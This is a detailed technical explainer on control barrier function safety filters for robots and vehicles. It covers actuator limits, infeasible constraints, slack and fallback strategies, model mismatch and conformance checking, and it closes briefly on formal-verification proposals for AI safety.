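Here k is a positive constant chosen by the designer. Where b₁ ≥ 0, no allowed input can push the system across x = 2. The filter has to keep b₁ nonnegative, which is possible here if k is at most 2. With k = 2, the protected set is x ≤ 1, the largest the actuator can maintain. With k = 1, it is x ≤ 0.5, which gives up states the actuator could have kept safe. With k = 3, it would be x ≤ 1.25, which the actuator can't maintain. For more complicated systems, the designer may have to repeat the step several times.

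Agrawal and Panagou prove that the system stays in the final set under any Lipschitz controller that meets the last condition, but they do not guarantee that the set is as large as possible. In one of their simulations, a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front but can brake at no more than 0.25 g. Ignoring air and rolling resistance, a car exactly 1.8 seconds behind can keep that gap only if it is at most about 4.4 m/s faster than the car in front. The method excludes faster approaches from the set in advance, and the filter kept the simulated car safe within its braking limit.

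### Backup controllers

A backup controller is a fixed emergency manoeuvre that respects the actuator limits, such as braking at 1.6 m/s². The designer also needs a backup set, a small set of states in which this controller is known to keep the system safe. For the cart, that could be standing still in front of the wall. At each update, the filter simulates the manoeuvre for a fixed time T. It accepts a state if the run stays safe and ends in the backup set.

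*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, a 2025 paper on backup methods, explains that in continuous time the filter's QP then always has a solution, because the manoeuvre itself satisfies the constraints. How much this restricts the cart depends on T. If T is 1 s, the cart cannot go faster than 1.6 m/s even if the wall is a kilometre away, because it could not stop within the simulated second. The choice of manoeuvre also matters, since a backup controller that brakes at only 0.8 m/s² would need 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s, twice the necessary distance. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, from August 2026, therefore searches for a controller and backup set that together protect more states.

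A longer simulation protects more states but takes more computing time per update. Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, store regions around backup runs that the filter has already checked. A new simulation only has to reach one of these regions, from which a chain of stored regions leads to the backup set. They prove that the backup controller never leaves the enlarged set and that every stored state reaches the backup set in finite time. In their simulation, a quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter simulation length T than the standard method.

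### Barriers on the input itself

Another approach treats the current input as part of the system's state and has the filter set its rate of change. An input limit then becomes an ordinary barrier constraint, such as u_max − u ≥ 0. In *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees*, Rabiee and Hoagg (2023) merge such barriers with the safety constraints into a single function and prove that their controller keeps the system within the resulting set.

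*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage et al., 2026) uses this approach with learned models of the vehicle, its controller and its safe set. The paper proves that the filter's QP always has a solution and that the input never exceeds its size or rate limits. The guarantee against collisions is weaker, because the QP may relax the safety constraints with a penalty and the learned safe set may contain errors.

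To train the safe set, they labelled a state safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated with steering limits and motor lag, would avoid a collision. This ruled out 0.34% of the sampled collision-free states below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s. Using one manoeuvre instead of 22 raised the overall share ruled out from about 2.6% to 6.5%.

On a published benchmark, the filter kept the input within its limits in every episode. A competing method that only penalised exceeding the limits during training kept the input within them in 53.38% of episodes, but it reached its goal in 89% of episodes, compared with 71% for the filter.

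In a racing simulation at 4 m/s, the car crashed or left the track on 12 of 200 layouts with the planner alone. With the learned filter added, it did so on none, but the number of layouts where it got stuck rose from 20 to 31. An analytical filter based on a simpler car model that omitted tyre saturation and actuator lag was unsafe on 70 layouts. At 6 m/s, the front tyres saturated and the learned filter steered the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues have not yet tested the learned filter on hardware.

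### Simulators without the real limits

A simulator that applies every command exactly can hide all of these problems. With perfect 2 m/s² brakes and almost continuous updates, the cart's simple filter would produce no violations, however many simulations were run. On a real cart with 1.6 m/s² brakes, every run in which the filter had to stop a moving cart would end past the wall.

Some models leave out inertia. Kim simulated a robot and a robot arm that could change speed instantly. Neither collided in any trial, even with the simple prediction rule that failed in about 90% of trials for the robot with inertia. Because both could always stop on the spot, these results are weak evidence that the filter works.

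Even when a simulator includes the right actuator limits, an easy test may not reveal the violation. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, a 2025 simulation study, compared filters that had to keep a vehicle's tilt within a limit. With a conventional high-order filter, the vehicle stayed within the limit in an easy scenario. When it had to follow a circular path, it exceeded the limit after 1.69 s and did not recover. A filter based on a precomputed invariant set kept the vehicle within the limit in both scenarios.

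Hardware tests can reveal effects that the simulator left out. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, a 2026 paper on a Unitree G1 robot, one filter kept a fast arm movement within its constraints in simulation but allowed small violations on the real robot, particularly at high speed. The paper lists delays in the actuators, communication and computation as differences from the simulation, along with noise, unmodelled friction and inaccurate inertia values. The experiment did not measure how much each contributed. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, from November 2026, the filter held the robot back at a constraint on hardware but not in simulation. The simulation used exact positions, while the real robot's pose lagged behind its commands and its estimates of the surroundings contained errors. The paper suggests that these differences, along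 with variation in how the operator moved, took the real robot into states near the boundary that the simulated one never reached.

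## Situations in which no action meets every constraint

A system can have no safe input even when its actuators are strong enough to meet each constraint separately, because two constraints can require opposite actions. Suppose the cart, which can brake at up to 2 m/s², is moving at 4 m/s and is 5 m from the wall. Then h is 1 m, and with α = 1 per second the barrier condition requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s². A second cart follows close behind, and the constraint that keeps it from running into the first currently limits the front cart's braking to 1.0 m/s². Stronger brakes would not help, because the front cart can already satisfy either constraint alone, but no braking rate is both at least 1.5 and at most 1.0 m/s².

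The filter's QP is then infeasible, and the filter has to do something that the safety theorem does not describe.

### Slack variables

Many filters let the solver relax the constraints at a price. Let r be the braking rate and r_nom the rate the driver proposes. The filter adds two slack variables, s₁ and s₂, and looks for the values that minimize

(r − r_nom)² + p(s₁² + s₂²) subject to r ≥ 1.5 − s₁ and r ≤ 1.0 + s₂

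where p is a large penalty. This problem always has a solution. With a large p the driver's wish hardly matters, and equal penalties split the conflict down the middle. The cart brakes at 1.25 m/s² and breaks both constraints by 0.25 m/s².

The compromise depends on how the designer sets the penalties. If the penalty on the wall's slack is nine times as large, the cart brakes at 1.45 m/s². The compromise also depends on the units of the constraint. Suppose the designer writes the wall constraint as a limit on ḣ, in metres per second. At 4 m/s, each m/s² of missing braking lowers ḣ by 2 m/s, so with equal penalties the cart would brake at 1.4 m/s².

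Quadratic penalties can also cause small shortfalls when there is no conflict. With p = 100, no follower and a coasting driver, the cart brakes at 1.485 m/s² instead of the required 1.5, because the last bit of braking would add more to the objective than it would remove in penalty. A penalty proportional to the slack avoids this if it is steep enough, but in a conflict such a penalty puts the whole violation on the constraint with the lower penalty.

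The cart can violate the barrier condition and still avoid a collision. When it brakes at 1.25 m/s², h falls at 1.5 m/s, but the condition allows only 1 m/s. If the cart keeps braking at this rate, h reaches zero after about 0.76 s. Until then, the cart can still stop in time if the follower drops back and the filter brakes fully. If the braking rate never changes, the cart hits the wall at about 1.9 m/s.

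The theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that every input meets the original condition. A weaker guarantee holds if the designer can show that the slack on ḣ never exceeds some value s. In that case, as with solver tolerances, h never falls below −s/α. *Power System CBFs* includes a bound of this kind for the combined effect of slack and slow updates. Unlike a solver's tolerance, which is a setting, the slack in a conflict depends on the situation, so the designer has to prove a limit on it separately.

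*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for uncrewed boats that uses slack. Each boat's filter assumes that every other vessel will make the worst possible move. It also assumes that its own boat can move at least as fast as its neighbours, which lets it satisfy the constraint for any one of them, but not necessarily for several at once. The QP sometimes has no solution, for example when boats start too close together or when wind and currents push them towards each other. The filter then adds slack, with a high penalty, only to the constraints that cause the problem, so that the others are not relaxed needlessly.

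In 100,000 simulated encounters, boats using only the filter had no collisions and 174 near misses. Paine and colleagues define a collision as a distance below 3 m and a near miss as one below 10 m. But the filter's constraint was a distance of 15 m, so every near miss broke it by more than 5 m, and an encounter at 12 m would break it without appearing in either count. When the boats also followed behaviours based on the maritime collision rules, near misses fell to 13. With those behaviours but no filter, there were 929 near misses and 34 collisions. The filter was evidently effective, but these figures don't show how often its constraint held.

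Slack can also be necessary from the start. Kurtz and Davydov (2026), in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*, tested a barrier filter on a generative model that turns random noise into a robot's path, step by step. With a field of round obstacles, the filter's QP was infeasible by default, so they relaxed it. They note that this removed the guarantee and that some paths collided. Their results table still lists an average violation of zero over 20 samples, so collisions were probably rare.

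### A solution at every future step

A filter needs a solution at every update. Control engineers call a filter recursively feasible if applying the solution of one QP always leads to a state in which the next QP also has a solution. If the first QP of such a filter has a solution, then by induction all the later ones do too.

The two carts show how this can fail. Suppose the front cart is moving at 4 m/s with 6 m left, so h is 2 m. The wall constraint now requires at least 1.0 m/s² and the follower constraint still allows at most 1.0, so the filter applies the only braking rate that satisfies both. A tenth of a second later, the wall constraint requires about 1.08 m/s² and no braking rate satisfies both. The conflict was already unavoidable at 6 m, because a cart that may brake at only 1.0 m/s² needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s.

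The designer can prevent this by treating the follower's limit as the brakes' limit. With h = d − v²/2, the cart starts braking earlier, and the barrier condition never requires more than 1.0 m/s² as long as h is at least zero. The filter is then recursively feasible, provided that the follower's limit never drops below 1.0 m/s².

Many theorems assume recursive feasibility without proving it. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) assumes in its safety theorem that the QP "remains feasible for all" future time, and states that it does not establish recursive feasibility. For one obstacle, a formula shows whether the drone can accelerate away hard enough. Two obstacles can require accelerations in conflicting directions even if the drone could avoid either one alone, so the check for several obstacles needs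 a small linear program.

Rahmadiansah simulated a drone flying among three obstacles, two of which lay on its planned route. With acceleration limits from 0.75 to 3 m/s², every recorded QP had a solution and the drone stayed out of the protected zones around the obstacles. At 0.5 m/s², the QP had no solution at 352 of about 2,200 recorded instants, and the drone went 1.415 m into a zone. The zones include a safety margin of only 0.45 m, so the drone would have hit an obstacle.

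At those instants, the filter fell back on the original controller's command, clipped to the acceleration limit. That controller ignores obstacles, and without any filter it went 1.421 m into a zone, only 6 mm deeper than with the filter. The failed run also followed the planned route more closely than any other run in the acceleration test. Its average error was 0.40 m, compared with 0.83 m at the next higher limit, so an engineer who judged the settings by tracking error would have picked the one that crashed.

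### Collisions that remain with a filter

Kim writes that researchers frequently neglect recursive feasibility, and the crowd simulation in the same review shows what can happen. Among 20 moving obstacles, the filter brought collisions down from 19.4% to 10.8% of episodes, not to zero. The robot in this test had no inertia and could stop on the spot, so it would always have been safe among fixed obstacles. With moving ones, the barrier condition gains a term:

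ḣ = ∇h(x)·u + ∂h/∂t

Each obstacle's constraint includes a term for the obstacle's own motion, which the robot cannot control. If one obstacle approaches from the left and another from the right, the first constraint may require the robot to move right and the second may require it to move left. Even when some movement would avoid both obstacles, the robot may be too slow to make it.

Besides such conflicts and the slow updates, Kim names model mismatch and numerical tolerances as possible reasons for the remaining collisions. The experiment did not separate these causes. Collision rates rose as the number of obstacles increased from 10 to 20. Competing constraints could explain this rise, but more obstacles also give every other kind of error more chances to cause a collision.

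The review argues that safety papers often hide the hardest part of the problem in an assumption, in this case that the QP always has a solution. Writing safety as a hard constraint proves nothing if the QP can become unsolvable, because the controller is then undefined. Kim also objects to papers that state a theorem for a general class of systems but test it only on a robot that can stop instantly. The review recommends that authors state which set of states they claim is safe, specify whether the claim holds in continuous time or only for sampled control, and show that an allowed input exists at every state in that set.

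Kim also distinguishes guaranteed safety from "safety-informed" control, in which unsafe behaviour is only penalised. The example is the second policy in the crowd simulation, which Kim trained with a penalty for breaking the barrier condition. Even without the filter, it collided less often than the ordinary policy, but nothing prevented it from choosing an unsafe action. A filter with slack doesn't guarantee safety either, because its solver can violate a constraint to better meet another goal.

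### Emergency braking in a cruise control

When the solver returns no valid answer, a car's safety filter usually falls back on full braking. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded why a simulated cruise control needed this fallback and what happened when it was used.

The car had to keep a gap of at least 3 m plus the distance it covers in 1.5 seconds. Every tenth of a second, the filter predicted the next state with several models of the car, which differed in mass, road slope and brake strength. Among the actions that met every constraint in every model with about 17 cm to spare, it searched for the one closest to the driving policy's proposal. The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the constraints hold after one step. It holds only if the action the car takes, including any fallback,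 satisfies the constraint in the nominal model with the full margin.

The filter used the fallback on 1,224 of 90,000 steps, over 180 episodes of 500 steps each. Zhou and colleagues could identify the cause exactly because harder braking never worsens any constraint in this model. If full braking fails the check, every other action fails too, and no solution exists. If it passes, a solution exists and the solver must have missed it. They analysed two versions of the filter, one with a fixed margin and one that adapted its margin and set of models during the drive.

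| Cause of the fallback | Steps, fixed margin | Of these, with a gap violation | Steps, adaptive | Of these, with a gap violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action met every constraint | 812 | 439 | 808 | 276 |
| The solver failed | 412 | 0 | 433 | 0 |

No fallback step ended in a collision.

After a solver failure, full braking still met every constraint, so the car took a valid action even though the solver had not found it. On the other 812 steps, the car took an action that broke at least one constraint, and the guarantee did not cover those steps. The gap was too short on more than half of them. It was long enough on the rest, probably because the filter required spare distance in its most pessimistic model and the simulated car often did better than that model predicted.

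By the filter's own models, full braking was the best action available, so a different fallback at that point would not have prevented the 439 violations. The car would have had to slow down earlier. Another filter in the same comparison let the car use up at most 20% of its remaining margin in one step. It needed the fallback on 0.89% of steps, compared with 1.36% for the first filter, and kept the gap throughout 170 of 180 episodes, compared with 149. Braking earlier may explain the difference.

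This study examines a constraint that the brakes could not meet, rather than a conflict between two constraints. It also shows that fallbacks are a poor proxy for violations. The fixed-margin filter used the fallback in 140 episodes, but only 31 episodes were unsafe, so at least 109 episodes had a fallback and no violation.

### Holding still, retreating or making the smallest change

The right fallback is less clear for a robot arm than for a car. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, compared four options in simulation. A neural network moved an arm that carried a conductive object past a charged battery. The object could cause a short circuit if it came close to both terminals at once. A filter predicted the object's position three steps ahead and rejected any action that would bring it within 20 mm of both.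 It then did one of the following:

- Holding cancels the commanded movement.
- Retreat moves the object away from the terminals.
- Barrier projection looks for a small correction to the command that meets a barrier condition.
- Sampled search tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the command, and takes the first acceptable one.

The table gives the results of 192 episodes for each option. A hazard means that the object came within 20 mm of both terminals at some point in the episode.

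| Fallback | Task completed | Hazard | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding eliminated most task completions and was no safer than retreating. The filter intervened ten times as often, probably because an arm that stays still tends to propose the same movement again. The two options that changed the command least left many more hazards. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the object staying close to the boundary after a small correction. Their test with a related rule supports this explanation, as a looser barrier condition raised the hazard rate from 10.9% to 17.7%.

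A QP filter is also designed to change the proposed action as little as possible, and its theorem allows a system to move right along the safety boundary, which is safe only if the predictions are exact. Here the filter assumed that the object would not rotate, and its margin was the same 20 mm that defined a hazard, so any error in the unsafe direction could count as a hazard.

In a second task, the filter kept a bowl at least 10 mm from each terminal. Retreating reduced the hazard rate from 9.4% to 6.2%, while the other three fallbacks left it unchanged. Cao and colleagues offer no safety proof for any of the four. In most of these interventions, the filter had only rejected a command, and an acceptable action may well have existed. Cao and colleagues report how often the search failed to find an acceptable action only for barrier projection. It failed in 9.0% of that method's interventions,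 and the arm then held still.

Retreat also needs somewhere to go. For the cart between the wall and its follower, moving away from one means moving towards the other.

### Finding conflicts and choosing what to give up

A program can prove that constraints conflict by adding them up. The cart's two constraints are −r ≤ −1.5 and r ≤ 1.0. Their sum is 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no r can satisfy both. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, states that a set of linear constraints either has a solution or has a weighted sum, with no negative weights, in which the inputs cancel and a contradiction remains. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the lemma to build a linear program that determines whether all the constraints can be met, however many there are. By contrast, the exact test in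 *Power System CBFs* checks each constraint separately against the input limits, so both of the cart's constraints would pass it.

When a filter detects a conflict, it can drop some constraints and enforce the rest in full. Rousseas and colleagues argue that adding slack can be worse than dropping constraints, because it may violate many constraints slightly when dropping one would be enough. Suppose the cart has a second follower, which tolerates braking of up to 1.1 m/s². With equal quadratic penalties on the slack, the filter brakes at 1.2 m/s² and violates all three constraints. If it drops the wall constraint, it can satisfy the other two.

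That is the largest set of constraints the cart can satisfy, but it is clearly the wrong choice. The method therefore lets the designer mark some constraints as hard, and the filter never drops those. If the wall constraint is hard, the filter drops both follower constraints and the cart brakes at 1.5 m/s².

Finding the largest set of compatible constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Rousseas and colleagues propose two approximate searches. One starts with compatible constraints and adds others in groups, while the other adds or removes them one at a time, which is slower but can find larger sets. In simulations of a robot crossing a field of up to 100 forbidden zones, half of them moving, both searches dropped about as many constraints as an established method. They were slightly slower on average but always finished within 0.07 s, whereas the established method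 sometimes took far longer. Their slowest runs would still take too long for a filter that updates every 0.01 s.

The first of these searches can miss the largest set because it only looks at inputs that satisfy the constraints it started with. Both searches assume that the hard constraints never conflict, which is the same kind of assumption the theorem made about the whole set. The filter does not enforce a constraint it drops, so the robot may drive through that zone. The feasibility test also checks only the current state, so it would find no conflict when the cart is 6 m from the wall and then find one a tenth of a second later.

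Preventing conflicts requires an argument that covers every state the system could reach. The cart's function h = d − v²/2 prevents them by combining both constraints. For some linear systems, the conditions given by Mousavi and colleagues guarantee that the QP always has a solution. A backup controller can also prevent conflicts if its emergency manoeuvre, such as braking the cart at 1.0 m/s², meets all constraints at once. Rahmadiansah suggests simpler measures, such as flying more slowly or accounting for obstacles earlier, which make conflicts less likely but do not rule them out.

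All of these arguments apply to the system as the designer modelled it. If the second cart is heavier than expected and can brake at only 0.8 m/s², rather than the 1.0 m/s² in the design, the front cart can again reach a state with no safe input.

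## Models that do not match the real system

Every safety proof is about a model, which consists of equations of motion, a bound on disturbances (effects that the equations leave out, such as wind or a slope) and an assumption that the controller has access to the system's state, exactly or within some error. The proof holds for a real machine only while the machine's behavior stays within what the model allows. Wrong actuator limits break this condition, and an error in any other part of the model can too.

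### Simulators that satisfy the assumptions

In a simulation, researchers can build the tested system to match the model. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, includes an early example. Its benchmark compared three ways of correcting a learned controller: replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, moving it to the nearest safe one, or letting the controller choose only among safe actions.

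In the harder of two tasks, a simulated quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane had to hover near a fixed point. At every step, the simulator added a random disturbance of between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s² to the horizontal and the vertical acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues computed a set of states in which at least one action would keep the quadrotor inside the set under any disturbance in that range. The filter accepted an action only if every state the quadrotor could reach by the next step was in the set. The proof therefore covered every disturbance the simulator could produce.

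One study trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. In the test episodes, every filtered version had a mean violation score of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a filter, three of the algorithms scored between 0.94 and 0.96, but one that chose from a short list of discrete actions also scored 0.00. A score of zero in this test therefore can't distinguish a controller with a safety proof from one that has only learned to stay safe.

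*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a filter that allowed no violations, in this case on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks. A small car had to reach a goal among four pillars, or drive quickly around a circle, without crossing a square wall. Before each action, the filter simulated that action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned emergency manoeuvre. It accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. The car had no violations in any of five training runs per task, which lasted 100,000 steps in the first task and 150,000 in the second. Another filter, which needed less computation and relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, let some violations through.

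Oh and colleagues call the first filter provably valid because a stopped car is safe. That argument holds only if the simulated manoeuvre matches what the car will do. The benchmark supplies no equations of motion, so the filter presumably runs the benchmark's own simulator, which would make its model exact.

Such results, with zero violations, are good evidence that the filter, the computed safe set and the code work together, since a serious bug in any of them would probably have caused violations. But they don't show that disturbances to a real quadrotor stay within 0.1 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems only if engineers check the model against recorded behaviour.

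### A steeper slope and a biased sensor

Suppose the cart's designer expects slopes of up to about 2%, which push the cart towards the wall at up to 0.2 m/s². The brakes deliver 2 m/s², so the designer counts on only 1.8 m/s² and uses h = d − v²/3.6. At 2 m/s, the filter starts braking 1.11 m from the wall. On level ground the cart stops 11 cm short, and on a 2% slope it stops at the wall.

On a 4% slope the push is 0.4 m/s², so the cart slows at only 1.6 m/s². It now needs 1.25 m to stop, which is 14 cm more than it has, and it hits the wall at about 0.67 m/s. From 4 m/s, it would be 56 cm short. As with weak brakes, faster updates would not help.

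Measurement errors produce a different pattern. Suppose the original cart is on level ground, with h = d − v²/4, and its distance sensor reads 10 cm too long. The filter starts braking when the true h is −0.1 m, so at any speed the cart needs 10 cm more track than it has, and it always hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s. If the speed sensor reads 5% low instead, the shortfall grows with the square of the speed, from 10 cm at 2 m/s to 39 cm at 4 m/s.

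Random noise can be less harmful than a constant bias. If each distance reading is off by a random amount of up to 10 cm and the filter runs 1,000 times a second, the cart takes about 50 readings while h falls from 10 cm to zero. At least one will almost certainly be low enough to trigger the brakes early, and this filter keeps braking until the cart stops.

### Violation rates as the model gets worse

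Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, tested one type of filter on systems that its model predicted with very different accuracy. For each system, they fitted a model to 10,000 recorded transitions made with random actions. They then measured the model's error on 2,000 other transitions and took the 95th percentile as a margin ρ. The filter required

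h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(current state) + ρ

with η = 0.9. If the true error never exceeds ρ and the filter always finds a valid action, the system stays safe. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation.

| System | Margin ρ | With the filter | Same learning algorithm, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole, tracking task | 0.0009 | 0% | 35.0% |
| Quadrotor, tracking task | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 12.5% |
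| Walker (two-legged robot with a speed limit) | 0.698 | 37.0% | 77.8% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot with a speed limit) | 1.782 | 82.8% | 97.9% |

When the running robots' feet hit the ground, the robots' speed changes too abruptly for the model to predict. A large ρ then requires more than the motors can deliver, so the filter uses slack and the guarantee no longer holds. On the Walker, a method that had no filter and instead adjusted a penalty for violations during training had violations on only 3.3% of steps.

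The comparison is rough, because the four margins have different units and the tasks differ in more than model error. Kushwaha and Biron also argue that the filter switches off deep in the unsafe region because every action there satisfies the condition, but this explanation looks wrong. At h = −10 on the Walker, the condition requires the next h to be at least −0.3, an enormous improvement for one step. The high slack rates they recorded on both robots are better explained by a condition that is impossible to satisfy than by one that every action satisfies.

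### Checking a model against recordings

Conformance checking tests whether a model allows everything the real system has been seen to do. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines the basic version as a set-inclusion test, and Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, extended it to robots that touch objects, where the motion changes abruptly on contact. The procedure is:

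1. Record runs of the real system, including the starting state and the commands.
2. For each run, compute the set of measurements that the model allows at every time step, given its disturbance bound.
3. Check whether every recorded measurement lies in the corresponding set.
4. If one does not, widen the disturbance bound until it does, and redo the safety proof with the new bound.

A recording of the cart might start at 4 m/s with full braking. With disturbances of up to 0.2 m/s², the model allows a speed between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s after one second. If the measured speed is 2.3 m/s, the bound has to rise to at least 0.3 m/s². The designer can then count on only 1.7 m/s² of braking, so from 4 m/s the filter must start braking 26 cm earlier.

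When a model includes several kinds of disturbance, there are many ways to widen their bounds. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, use a linear program to find the smallest bounds with which the model covers every recording. The program gives each disturbance a scaling factor and minimizes a weighted sum of these factors, with the largest weights on the disturbances that most enlarge the predicted sets. The method does not change the equations of motion, so it treats any error in them as a disturbance.

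Sometimes a model cannot match the real system, however wide its disturbance bounds are. If the cart's model allows disturbances only in its acceleration but the wheels slip, the measured distance will not match the measured speed, and no acceleration can account for both. The designer then has to add a disturbance to the equation for distance. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) shows that where a disturbance appears can be informative. It applied conformance checking to a quadrotor and found the ground effect (the extra lift close to the ground) almost entirely in the vertical speed, as the physics predicts.

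A check of the model against recordings of the real system should be as strict as the proved property requires. Lützow and colleagues give the example of a pendulum at rest that gets one unknown push, left or right, and then keeps its new angle for the next step. The model allows "left" and "right" at both steps, so a recording of left followed by right passes if each step is checked separately, even though no single run of the model can produce it. Checking each step separately is enough for a property such as "never past the wall", but a property about the order of events needs a stricter check, in which one run of the model has to reproduce the whole recording.

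### Why recordings cannot prove the bound

A recording can show that a disturbance bound is too small. Even if every recorded disturbance stays within the bound, a later run may exceed it, for example on a steeper slope than any in the recordings. Lützow and colleagues state that exact conformance "cannot be certified from finite data" and prove a probabilistic guarantee instead.

The argument is simplest for the cart, with a single disturbance. Suppose the designer records 500 runs and sets the bound to the largest disturbance among them. If the next run comes from the same conditions, each of the 501 runs is equally likely to have the largest disturbance, so the chance that the new run exceeds the bound is 1 in 501. If a fleet makes 1,000 such runs a day, about two a day should fall outside the model. We can't tell from this calculation how far outside they will be.

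For a model with d scaling factors and n recorded runs, the average chance that a new run falls outside the model is at most d/(n + 1). Lützow and colleagues also prove a stronger result that applies to the particular model the designer gets, rather than to the average. Their pendulum model has five scaling factors, and 500 recordings give a confidence above 99.9999% that it covers at least 95% of new runs. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

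A test of these bounds used a simulated pendulum 5% longer than the model assumed. Of 2,400 models fitted to different sets of recordings, five had coverage below the 99% confidence bound, which permits up to 24 such models.

The probability calculated from the recordings applies only if later use resembles them. If the designer records the cart on a dry floor, the probability does not apply on a wet one. The calculation also uses measured distances, not the true distances. If a sensor reads 10 cm too long during both recording and operation, the cart can pass the check with a perfect score and still hit the wall.

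Learning makes the first requirement hard to meet. Kushwaha and Biron measured their model's errors while the robot moved at random, but a trained controller visits other states, where the errors may be larger. Even without this shift, their margin would be too small for a long run. It is set at the 95th percentile, so 5% of errors exceed it, or about 50 in an episode of 1,000 steps. Some of these may not cause a violation, because the error may be in the safe direction or the system may be far enough from the limit. But to guarantee that 98% of such episodes are safe, with two constraints each, the chance of an error exceeding the margin would have to be at most 1 in 100,000 per constraint and step. Kushwaha and Biron note that 2,000 measurements can't establish such a small chance, and that at least about 100,000 would be needed.

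### Monitoring the model during operation

A runtime model monitor repeats the conformance check while the system operates. After each step, it computes which states the model allowed from the previous state and command, and raises an alarm if the measured state is not among them. Kushwaha and Biron recommend such a check, which compares each new prediction error with ρ.

Under the 0.2 m/s² disturbance bound, the cart's speed can change by at most 0.02 m/s during 0.1 s of coasting. On the 4% slope, the speed increases by 0.04 m/s, so a monitor with precise enough readings raises an alarm after one step. If the slope begins 3 m before the wall and the cart is moving at 2 m/s, it has about 2.8 m left at the alarm and needs only 1.3 m to stop. The filter can then switch to h = d − v²/3.2, which allows for the steeper slope, and the cart is safe again under the new assumption. But if the slope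 begins 1.11 m before the wall, the filter is already braking fully when the alarm comes, and the cart still hits the wall.

After a mismatch between the model and the real system, the original proof no longer guarantees that the system will stay safe. The system needs a second proof, with weaker assumptions, that covers its state when the alarm is raised. A designer can prepare for this by starting with several models. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* summarizes two methods by Fulton and Platzer. The first (2018) combines a monitor with a list of actions proved safe, and it is safe if the initial model is correct. The second (2019) starts with several models and requires only that at least one of them is correct at all times.

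A monitor also misses some errors. The constant 10 cm error in the cart's distance sensor cancels out when the monitor compares consecutive readings, so every transition looks normal until the cart hits the wall. A speed sensor that reads 5% low is easier to catch, because at 2 m/s the cart moves 20 cm in 0.1 s, while the measured speed predicts only 19 cm.

### What the controller cannot see

Even a perfect model of the cart's motion cannot prevent a crash if the sensor detects the wall too late. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, the car detected objects up to 3 m away in one task and 6 m in the other, according to the extended version of the paper (2025). A cart moving at 4 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop. If its sensor range is 3 m, it will still be moving at 2 m/s when it hits the wall. The designer can prevent this by treating the edge of the sensor's range as a wall. The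 filter then keeps the speed below √(2 × 2 × 3) ≈ 3.5 m/s, even on an empty track.

Many filters also limit the number of objects they consider. Guo and colleagues' filter considers only the nearest three, but the nearest objects are not always the most dangerous. A parked cart 3 m away may be less dangerous than one 6 m away that is approaching at 4 m/s.

A filter that has only an estimate of the state can stay safe by choosing an action that is safe for every state consistent with that estimate. Suppose the distance reading is at most 10 cm too long and the speed reading at most 5% too low. The filter then subtracts 10 cm from the distance and divides the speed by 0.95. With a speed reading of 2 m/s, it starts braking at a distance reading of 1.21 m instead of 1 m. This restores the guarantee as long as the error limits are correct. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore notes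 that an autonomous system with a safety proof also needs a verified perception module. Verifying a module that uses a camera and a neural network is often harder than proving that the motion is safe.

The behavior of other people and vehicles is even harder to bound. Designers often weaken the property to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations. A test that counts every collision then measures a different property from the one that was proved.

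### Proofs about AI systems in an open world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this kind of guarantee to advanced AI systems. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

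The main objection is to the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model physically, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A proof might be flawless even though its model differs from the real world in a way that matters.

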